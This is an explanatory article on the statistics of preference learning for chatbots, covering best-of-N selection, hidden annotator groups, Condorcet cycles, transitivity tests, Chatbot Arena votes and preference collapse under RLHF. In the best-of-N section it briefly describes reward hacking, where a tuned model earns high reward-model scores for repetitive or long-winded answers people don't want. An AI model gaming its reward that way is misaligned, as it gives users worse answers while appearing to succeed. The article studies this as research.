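### Choosing the best of many answers

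Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot writes $N$ answers, and the software returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Because the top estimate is often an overestimate, Liu, Lu and Sun instead pick the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. They would choose an answer with an estimated reward of 0.9 and a bound of 0.6 over one with an estimate of 1.0 and a bound of 0.2. They prove that the expected loss compared with always choosing the best candidate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, provided the data cover the kinds of answers that are best.

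They tested the rule with up to 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts, using Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model, as the judge. They compared four versions of best-of-N with their cautious counterparts at five values of $N$. The cautious rule scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For plain best-of-N, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. The results have no error bars, and the 20 comparisons reuse the same prompts, so scoring higher in 17 of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

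A bigger problem in the same results is that both methods did worse as $N$ rose from 40 to 128. The judge's average score for plain best-of-N fell from 294.7 to 244.3, and the cautious rule's score fell by almost the same amount, from 299.8 to 249.7. Searching through more answers seems to have turned up more that the reward model overrated, and the confidence bounds did little to prevent this.

The confidence bounds on the rewards measure only the error from having a limited number of votes, not errors in the form of the model. They also depend on an arbitrary choice of origin for the features. Subtracting the same numbers from the features of every answer to a prompt leaves all estimated reward differences unchanged, but it changes the standard errors of the individual rewards and so can change which answer has the highest lower bound. Using standard errors for differences from a fixed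 reference answer would at least make the choice explicit.

Tuning a chatbot on a reward model can make this worse, because the tuned chatbot writes answers unlike those the annotators compared. Liu, Shi and Sun call this a distribution shift and connect it with reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores for answers people don't want, such as repetitive or long-winded ones. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model limits the shift, but an interval that was valid for the original answers is not guaranteed to be valid for the new ones.

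### Hidden groups behind the same votes

In Liu, Lu and Sun's model, all annotators share one reward function and differ only in how faithfully they follow it, so someone with different values would look irrational. An alternative is to look for groups with different preferences, but pairwise votes may not contain enough information to find them.

Suppose that half of all people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote then splits evenly. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pairwise vote still splits evenly. The compromise answer is B in the first population and A in the second, but a developer who collects one anonymous vote per person can't tell the populations apart. Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*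 (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for such three-way preferences because two-way comparisons generally don't identify hidden types of annotator.

The average reward across groups has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the ranking of answers by average reward can't be learned from anonymous votes. In one of its examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones just as strongly, and a third slightly prefer medium ones (1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of votes, because a vote doesn't record how strongly somebody feels.

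Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then approximately correct the fit for this variation. They acknowledge that whether the average reward is the right target is a social question.

An even split between two answers can have several causes. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish people who answer at random, people who hold firm but opposite views, and people who have no preference but must choose anyway. To measure firm disagreement, they ask each person the same question twice. They then take the rate at which two different people disagree, subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, and double the result. If those rates are 50% and 10%, firm disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An option to abstain identifies people who have no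 preference. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that people don't just remember and repeat their first answer.

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state at the time also affects the label. Preference datasets typically record only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so analysts could not detect this effect.

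### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Because human votes are expensive, developers can try to choose the most informative comparisons, which statisticians call experimental design. If $p$ is the probability that people prefer the first answer and $\Delta\phi$ the difference in features, one comparison contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

to the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split. A close call between very different answers is therefore worth the most. A common rule, D-optimality, selects the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the total information, which roughly minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a version that also chooses the annotator. In the rationality model, an annotator with twice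 the rationality provides about four times as much information on a close call.

The benefit of selecting comparisons depends on the method. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested whether five algorithms learned faster from comparisons they selected than from random ones. Three clearly did. One based on dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, did not. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, did better on average with selected comparisons, but the difference was not clearly significant.

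The choice of comparisons and annotators can also change what the model learns. Shirali and colleagues show that when groups disagree, standard fitting ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives shown with it. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew survey questions, they calculated that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136, even with unlimited data. Picking "rational" annotators carries a similar risk because it may exclude people who disagree with the majority.

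Some selection rules remove information needed to fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes pairs in which the preferred answer is always the highest-scoring of $N$. The lower-scoring answer never wins, so a 55–45 split in people's preferences can no longer be distinguished from a 95–5 split. The usual confidence interval formulas may also fail when the choice of each comparison depends on earlier votes. Liu, Shi and Sun consider valid inference under such conditions largely an open problem.

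### Two chances to be right

Doubly robust estimation offers some protection against a bad preference model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method from research on medical treatments and other causal questions. The method combines a model of what people prefer with a model of how often the original chatbot produced each answer. With enough data, it gives the right result if either model is correct.

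Suppose a new chatbot writes short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10%. People prefer its short answers to a rival's 80% of the time and its long answers 40% of the time, so its true win rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. A poor preference model predicts 60% for both, which gives an estimate of 0.60. But the developer also has votes on answers from an older chatbot, which wrote short and long ones equally often. In those votes, short answers won 20 percentage points more often than predicted and long ones 20 points less often. Weighting these errors by how often the new chatbot writes each length gives a correction of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, which raises the estimate to the true 0.76. If the preference model had been right, its errors would have averaged zero for both lengths, and the estimate would have been correct even with the wrong weights.

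When both models are slightly wrong, the loss depends on the product of their errors, so two small errors have little effect. A developer that generated the answers itself knows how likely each one was, which makes one of the two models easy to get right. The preference model doesn't have to be Bradley–Terry. But the correction relies on votes about answers that the old chatbot wrote. If the new one produces an answer that was rare in the old data, a few votes receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If the old chatbot never produced that kind of answer, no votes are available for the correction.

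## Cyclic preferences that no reward score can represent

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who analyzed it. Three labelers are enough to produce one. Suppose the first ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third labelers prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. A reward model that matched all three majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible, even though each labeler is consistent.

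Cycles can also arise by chance. If each of three labelers is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle appears only if the labelers hold the three rankings above, in any order, or their reversals. That makes 12 combinations, so the probability is 12/216 = 1/18, or 5.6%. With a very large number of labelers, the probability rises to about 8.8%.

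### Grades of transitivity

Preferences without such loops are called transitive, but researchers use the word for several conditions of different strength. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) list these conditions in order of strength in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The conditions differ in how many people must then prefer A to C.

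| Condition | Share who must prefer A to C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry form | The odds must multiply | Exactly 77.8% |

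The last figure is the product of odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) and odds of 2.33 (70 to 30), or 3.5 to 1. Each condition implies the ones above it in the table. If 75% of people preferred A to C, preferences would be strongly transitive but would not fit the Bradley–Terry model. At 55% they would be only weakly transitive, and at 45% there would be a cycle. When no vote is tied, weak transitivity is equivalent to having no majority cycles.

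### The impossibility theorem

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which Su co-wrote and the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, uses the weakest of these conditions. Under this condition, a reward model captures a group's preferences if, for every pair of answers, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. The size of the majority doesn't matter, and the scores don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

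Their first theorem is that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out a reward model by the same contradiction as in the three-labeler example. If there are no cycles, the answers can be ordered so that each one beats all those after it, and any scores that decrease along this order represent the preferences. Checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle; otherwise B beats D, and A, B and D form one.

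The second theorem concerns how likely a cycle is. With $n$ answers and at least three labelers who each pick a ranking at random,

$$P(\text{cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The proof for three labelers is short. Divide the answers into separate groups of three. Each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, and the groups are independent of each other, so the probability that none of them does is $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}$, where $\lfloor n/3\rfloor$ is the number of complete groups. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 answers, 84% with 100 and 99% with 300. The true probabilities are higher, because the argument ignores every triple that straddles two groups.

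Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler picks a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next in the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. The bound still holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

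### A small panel and a large population

The Luce model has a property that changes what the second theorem means for alignment. Under it, the probability that a labeler ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards $\log\lambda_i$ and $\log\lambda_j$. The population as a whole therefore has preferences that a reward model can represent perfectly. The cycles in the theorem occur in the majority votes of a small panel drawn from that population, and they are sampling noise. When all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, and the panel's cycles again come from chance alone.

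If three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1, then 67% of the population prefers the first to the second, 67% the second to the third, and 80% the first to the third. The majority preferences of a panel of three labelers have a 2.5% chance of forming a cycle. For a panel of 101, the chance is below 0.1%, because its majorities almost always match the population's.

In the proof, if the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, the guaranteed chance that a given triple cycles in a given direction is 1 in 13,824 with three labelers, but only about 1 in 8 million with five. The theorem holds the number of labelers fixed while the number of answers grows without limit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mistakenly describes cycles as becoming near-certain as the number of labelers grows. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both numbers grow together,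 and they acknowledge that in practice labelers usually rank only a few answers.

If the panel is the group that matters, such as a committee of five who will use the chatbot, its cycles are part of the preferences the developer wants to capture. But a developer usually wants to serve a much larger public, and in that case a method should smooth away a small panel's cycles.

Real populations need not follow the Luce model. If a third of the public held each of the three rankings in the opening example, the cycle would persist however many people the developer asked. To gauge roughly how common cycles are, Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six rankings at random and found a cycle about 6% of the time, but real opinions are not distributed this way.

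The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks all the answers without ties, which is hard to believe when a chatbot can write thousands of nearly identical replies. People forced to rank replies they can't tell apart would rank them arbitrarily, and the resulting cycles would not reflect anything they want. Liu and colleagues argue that real people's inconsistency strengthens the case against reward models. Some of that inconsistency may strengthen it, but some probably comes from people guessing.

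### When a cycle does harm

How much a cycle matters depends on its margins and its position. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first answer beats the second with 51% of votes, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. No reward model can capture all three majorities. But a fourth answer beats each of the others with between 51% and 53% of votes. If every pair were compared equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting would rank the answers by their average win rate, and the fourth would come first despite the cycle among the other three.

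Even among the top answers, a cycle of 51% majorities means only that the scores contradict a slight majority on one comparison. A cycle of two-thirds majorities is more serious, because two-thirds of people would prefer another answer to whichever one the chatbot gave. Any method that settles on a single answer would have the same problem.

Bradley–Terry fitting can also pick the wrong winner when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both other colors by three votes to two, so the majority's order is blue, red, green, and a reward model could represent it. But all five people prefer red to green, so red wins seven pairwise votes in total, compared with six for blue and two for green. Bradley–Terry fitting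 therefore puts red first.

This may be the more important problem for developers, since it can arise without an unusual pattern of opinion. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the aim. Red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people like blue least, so red might satisfy someone looking for a compromise but not someone who wants majority rule.

### Two new tests and the data they need

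Most tests of transitivity make it the null hypothesis, so they can detect violations but can't confirm that preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is evidence that the answers can be ranked.

The test needs $n$ independent votes on every pair. For each triple, take the shares who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, following the loop round. A violation requires all three shares to be at least one half, or all three to be at most one half, without all being exactly one half. The test measures how far a share $q$ is from an even split by

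$$D(q)=2n\big[q\log(2q)+(1-q)\log(2(1-q))\big].$$

For each triple, the test adds up $D$ separately for the shares above and below one half and keeps the smaller total. The test statistic is the smallest of these totals over all triples. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects the null if the statistic exceeds 4.23.

Suppose each pair receives 100 votes, and 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 30% prefer C to A. The two shares above one half contribute about 4.03 each, for a total of 8.05, and the share below one half contributes 16.5. The statistic is the smaller of the two totals, 8.05, so the analyst concludes that preferences are weakly transitive. If the first two shares were 55% instead, the statistic would be 2.0 and the test would be inconclusive.

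Because every triple has to pass, the test needs no correction for the number of triples. Toyoda proves that the worst-case type I error is the same for any number of items as for three. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 votes per pair, the error rate stayed close to 5% in the least favorable case. An earlier procedure, which assumes that no pair is evenly split, had an error rate far above 5% in that case, though it was generally more powerful when every preference was weak, at 55–45.

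Toyoda did not apply the test to real votes, and few preference datasets would have enough votes for it. Fifteen answers to one prompt form 105 pairs, so even 100 votes per pair would take 10,500. Near-ties, which are likely among similar answers, would need many more. Okahara and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that calculates a probability for each grade of transitivity instead of testing one of them. They applied it to dominance contests among animals.

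Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test the stricter condition that the average outcome of every comparison equals the difference between the two items' scores. Their method is for outcomes measured on a scale, such as a margin of victory. Suppose A beats B by 2 points on average, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0 and −1, which predict margins of 1, 1 and 2. Each prediction is off by one point. The test squares these errors, weights each by the number of comparisons for that pair, and checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain.

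In this example A still beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so there is no Condorcet cycle. Singh and Davidov call such a triple cyclical because the margins don't add up. A rejection is therefore evidence against the scoring formula, but not necessarily against the existence of a ranking.

The new test is much more powerful than the classical method of Kendall and Smith, which counts the triples that form cycles. In a simulation with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and two inconsistent triples, it detected the inconsistency 81.8% of the time, against 7.8% for the classical test. It also rejected the scoring formula in all nine seasons of US professional basketball tested, with p-values of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the other eight. This may be because some teams are well suited to beating particular opponents. The test also assumes independent errors, so changes in a team's strength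 during the season could contribute.

Basketball results are not evidence of what people want from a chatbot, but the theory shows that the test has no power on preference data if the comparisons contain no loops. A dataset with only two answers per prompt has no loops, so it can't reveal a cycle among answers to the same prompt, however many prompts it covers.

### Human votes on chatbots

The largest body of human votes analyzed for this purpose comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They asked whether the Bradley–Terry formula holds for closely related models, and allowed the log-odds for related pairs to be a multiple $k$ of the score difference:

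$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}=k_{ij}(s_i-s_j).$$

For unrelated models $k=1$, and the Bradley–Terry model requires $k=1$ for every pair. Excluding ties, the estimated $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation (1.14 to 1.34), and 1.12 for other models from the same company (1.01 to 1.19). For example, the scores of the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 against other models imply that the larger should win 60.3% of their direct contests, but it won 64.7% of 7,797.

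Chance is a poor explanation for these results. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the three multipliers was 177.6, well above the threshold of about 8 for significance at the 5% level, and it was still 104 after correcting for extra variation in the votes. A smaller set of 2025 votes supported the same conclusion. The size of the effect for versions of the same model is less certain, because it fell to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues included all ties.

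Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. A slightly better version therefore beats its near-copy more consistently than it would beat an unrelated model of the copy's overall quality.

Such a pattern can break strong transitivity without creating a cycle. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, with scores 0.5 apart, and an unrelated model C scores 0.1 below B. If the gap between A and B is multiplied by $k=1.37$, A beats B 66.5% of the time but beats the weaker C only 64.6% of the time. The order A, B, C is still correct, because a positive multiplier never changes which model is favored. Consistent with this, Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models designed to capture cycles barely improved predictions of new votes, and their correction barely changed the leaderboard.

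These human votes reject the Bradley–Terry form but show little evidence of Condorcet cycles. They compare whole models, averaged over many prompts, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel out. A reward model scores answers to one prompt at a time, so the most important question for RLHF is whether preferences cycle among answers to the same prompt, and this remains largely untested.

### Language models' own choices

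Researchers have also tested whether language models' own choices are transitive. The results matter when developers use a model to judge other models' answers, but they are not evidence about human preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair within a set repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

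The null hypothesis was that each item has one score and the model's choices depend on those scores plus independent noise. This implies strong transitivity. The researchers measured how far each triple fell short of it and averaged the shortfalls. To see how large this average would be by chance, they simulated 1,000 datasets from a fitted curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows.

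They rejected the null in nearly all cases. To rule out effects of wording and order, they repeated the test within each combination of wording and order. The 27 reported results, each for one model on one task, were all significant at the 5% level, most with the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations allow. With so many repeated choices, even a trivial departure can be statistically significant, and the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

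Strong transitivity can fail without a cycle, but some cycles occurred. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The simulated null is only approximate because, when scores are widely spread, a lead in average win rate is an imperfect substitute for a difference in scores.

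Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single one. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from correlated noise, such as the effect of similarity that Bakshi and colleagues propose for human voters.

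In the mixture fitted to human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, 59% of the weight went to a component that favored protecting children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that favored protecting people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A majority cycle among people with consistent rankings requires this kind of disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't show that a cycle exists.

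A model's inconsistent comparisons can come from factual errors as well as from conflicting values. When comparing cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the dominant one. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% across the dataset. Since the cities have a correct order, these inconsistencies probably come from factual errors about Denver.

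## Whether a tuned model keeps minority preferences

Even if a developer has overcome the problems described so far, so that majority preferences contain no cycles and the reward model's scores reproduce exactly how people vote, the tuning step itself usually changes the proportions. For example, if 70% of people prefer the answer "coffee" when a user asks for a drink suggestion and 30% prefer "tea", the tuned chatbot usually won't suggest coffee 70% of the time.

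### What tuning does to a 70–30 split

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model (usually the fine-tuned one), is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

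$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Dividing the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible tuned model is

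$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Because reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds, the formula for two answers becomes

$$\text{tuned odds}=\text{reference odds}\times(\text{preference odds})^{1/\beta}.$$

The preference odds for coffee are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The result depends heavily on the other two quantities:

| Reference model suggests coffee | β | Tuned model suggests coffee |
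|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 80% | 1 | 90.3% |
| 20% | 1 | 36.8% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |

Only the first row reproduces the vote. In the second and third rows, the reference model's own probabilities distort it, enough in the third to make tea the more common suggestion. In the last row, a weak penalty magnifies the majority's lead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same two-answer formula and concludes that RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority. Liu and colleagues note that developers typically use a small $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$ and an even reference, a 51–49 vote would become a 98–2 split in the tuned model's answers.

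A stronger penalty would reduce this effect but also keep the tuned model closer to the reference. The penalty also does little to protect minority preferences. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps a probability above zero if the reference model gave it one, and describes this as avoiding collapse. But that probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, the chatbot suggests tea to about one user in 4,800.

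### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They emphasize the reference model's role. When they generated pairs of answers with two small models, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

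They suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about one half, adding ten tokens to an answer makes it about 1,000 times less probable. A large imbalance in the reference model's probabilities can also suppress the majority's choice. If the reference model suggested coffee 1% of the time, tuning with $\beta=1$ would raise this only to 2.3%.

Their remedy is a different penalty. They look for a function $R$ such that maximizing $\sum_i \pi_i\,[r_i+R(\pi_i)]$ gives probabilities that match the reward model, $\pi_i=e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. At the maximum, calculus requires

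$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}.$$

Matching also means that $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives the differential equation

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0,$$

whose solutions are $R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+C_2/\pi$. The constants don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, so the developer should maximize reward plus entropy. This is equivalent to standard RLHF with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that treats all answers as equally likely.

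The method produced gibberish when applied directly. OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model, had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Almost every possible string of tokens is meaningless, and a reward model fitted to sensible answers can't reliably score the rest. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the usual penalty elsewhere.

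They measured success by generating two answers to each test prompt and calculating the divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for those answers and the reward model's preference. In the headline results, the new method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B with $\beta=1$, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B with $\beta=0.1$. On Llama-2-7B with $\beta=0.1$, the best improvement was only 13%.

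The improvement had drawbacks in the main Llama comparison, where perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to increase it. These entropy values are too low for whole answers and are probably averages per token, so the longer answers could still vary more overall. The thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 also make sense only for single tokens, whereas the theorem concerns whole answers.

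Another problem is that the method matches preferences between wordings, not between opinions. Suppose the chatbot has one wording for suggesting coffee and ten for suggesting tea, and people prefer the coffee answer to each tea answer by 70 to 30. Exact matching gives the coffee answer a weight of 2.33 and the tea answers a total weight of 10, so the chatbot suggests coffee only 19% of the time.

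Later researchers have pursued this diagnosis and proposed other remedies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and lists a strong KL penalty among the usual ways to limit it. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' account, since the reward dominates the formula when $\beta$ is small and the reference model dominates when $\beta$ is large.

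### Alignment as a game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, does without reward scores. The developer fits a neural network that estimates what share of people prefer one answer to another. Two language models then play a game in which each gives an answer to the same prompt and tries to have people prefer its own:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi').$$

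Training aims for a Nash equilibrium between two models, where neither can do better by changing how often it gives each answer. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the game resembles rock-paper-scissors, and at equilibrium each model gives every answer a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats each of the others by majority. If one does, always giving that answer beats any other strategy. Otherwise, a model that always gave the same answer would lose to an opponent that gave an answer that beats it.

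They also show that winners become rare as the number of answers grows. With $m$ labelers and $n$ answers, the probability that a winner exists shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is $m/2$ rounded up. For three labelers this is $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundredfold increase in answers makes a winner roughly ten times less likely. For five it is $n^{-2/3}$, and for any even number $1/n$. Mathematicians had already established the rate for odd panels whose members pick rankings completely at random. Liu and colleagues extend it to the Luce model with bounded weights.

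Like their theorem on cycles, the result describes a small panel's votes. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the answer with the greatest weight beats all the others, so Nash learning would give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, fully optimized Nash learning and RLHF with a vanishing penalty produce the same single answer. With only two answers and no tie, one always beats the other. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses this case to show that both methods would pick coffee every time, even if only a slim majority preferred it.

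When Nash learning does mix answers, the proportions may not match the share of people who like each answer best. Suppose 20% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. At equilibrium, the model gives A 20% of the time, B 60%, and C 20%. B and C are each the first choice of 40% of people, but the model gives B three times as often as C.

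Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether different payoffs could fix this. They replaced the share $t$ who prefer an answer with a payoff $\Psi(t)$. The game always picks a majority winner when one exists if and only if $\Psi(t)$ is at least $\Psi(1/2)$ when $t > 1/2$ and below it when $t < 1/2$. An imperfect estimate of preferences is therefore enough to find the winner if it identifies each majority correctly. But they also proved that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise votes guarantees a unique equilibrium with the desired proportions, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

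### Diversity in recent models

All these results describe fully optimized models. Developers usually stop earlier, so Liu and colleagues expect partial collapse in practice. Recent measurements show a large loss of variety, but much of it happens before preference tuning.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and the final version that answers directly kept 34%.

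The reasoning version lost 62% in supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing overall after that, perhaps because its fine-tuning answers came from only two other models. The direct version lost 38% in fine-tuning, another 23% in direct preference optimization (a variant of RLHF without a separate reward model), and 5% in a final round of reinforcement learning.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds strong convergence after supervised fine-tuning, in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 model families, and traces it to patterns already latent in the pretrained models. Xiao and colleagues' practical method would have trouble restoring what is lost at this stage, because it uses the fine-tuned model to decide where to encourage variety.

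A model's answers can become less varied without losing viewpoints. On PRISM, whose prompts include many contested topics, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its diversity, yet its answers still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real differences of view or incoherence. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study in which tuned models' answers differed less from one another but each included more perspectives. For example, a chatbot that told everyone about both coffee and tea would still include the minority preference, even though its answers didn't vary.

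A more direct test compares a model's probabilities with what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that pretrained models matched human behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, with an effect size of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, but it grew across successive generations of the Qwen models.

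### When a model should not match the vote

Matching people's preferences is a poor goal when a question has a correct answer or a response could be dangerous. If 10% of labelers believe a medical myth, a model that matched them would repeat it to one user in ten. If 5% of labelers prefer an answer with dangerous instructions, someone who asked a matched model 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting them. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require matching only for opinion prompts with no single correct answer. A developer would still have to identify those prompts, and many requests mix facts with values.

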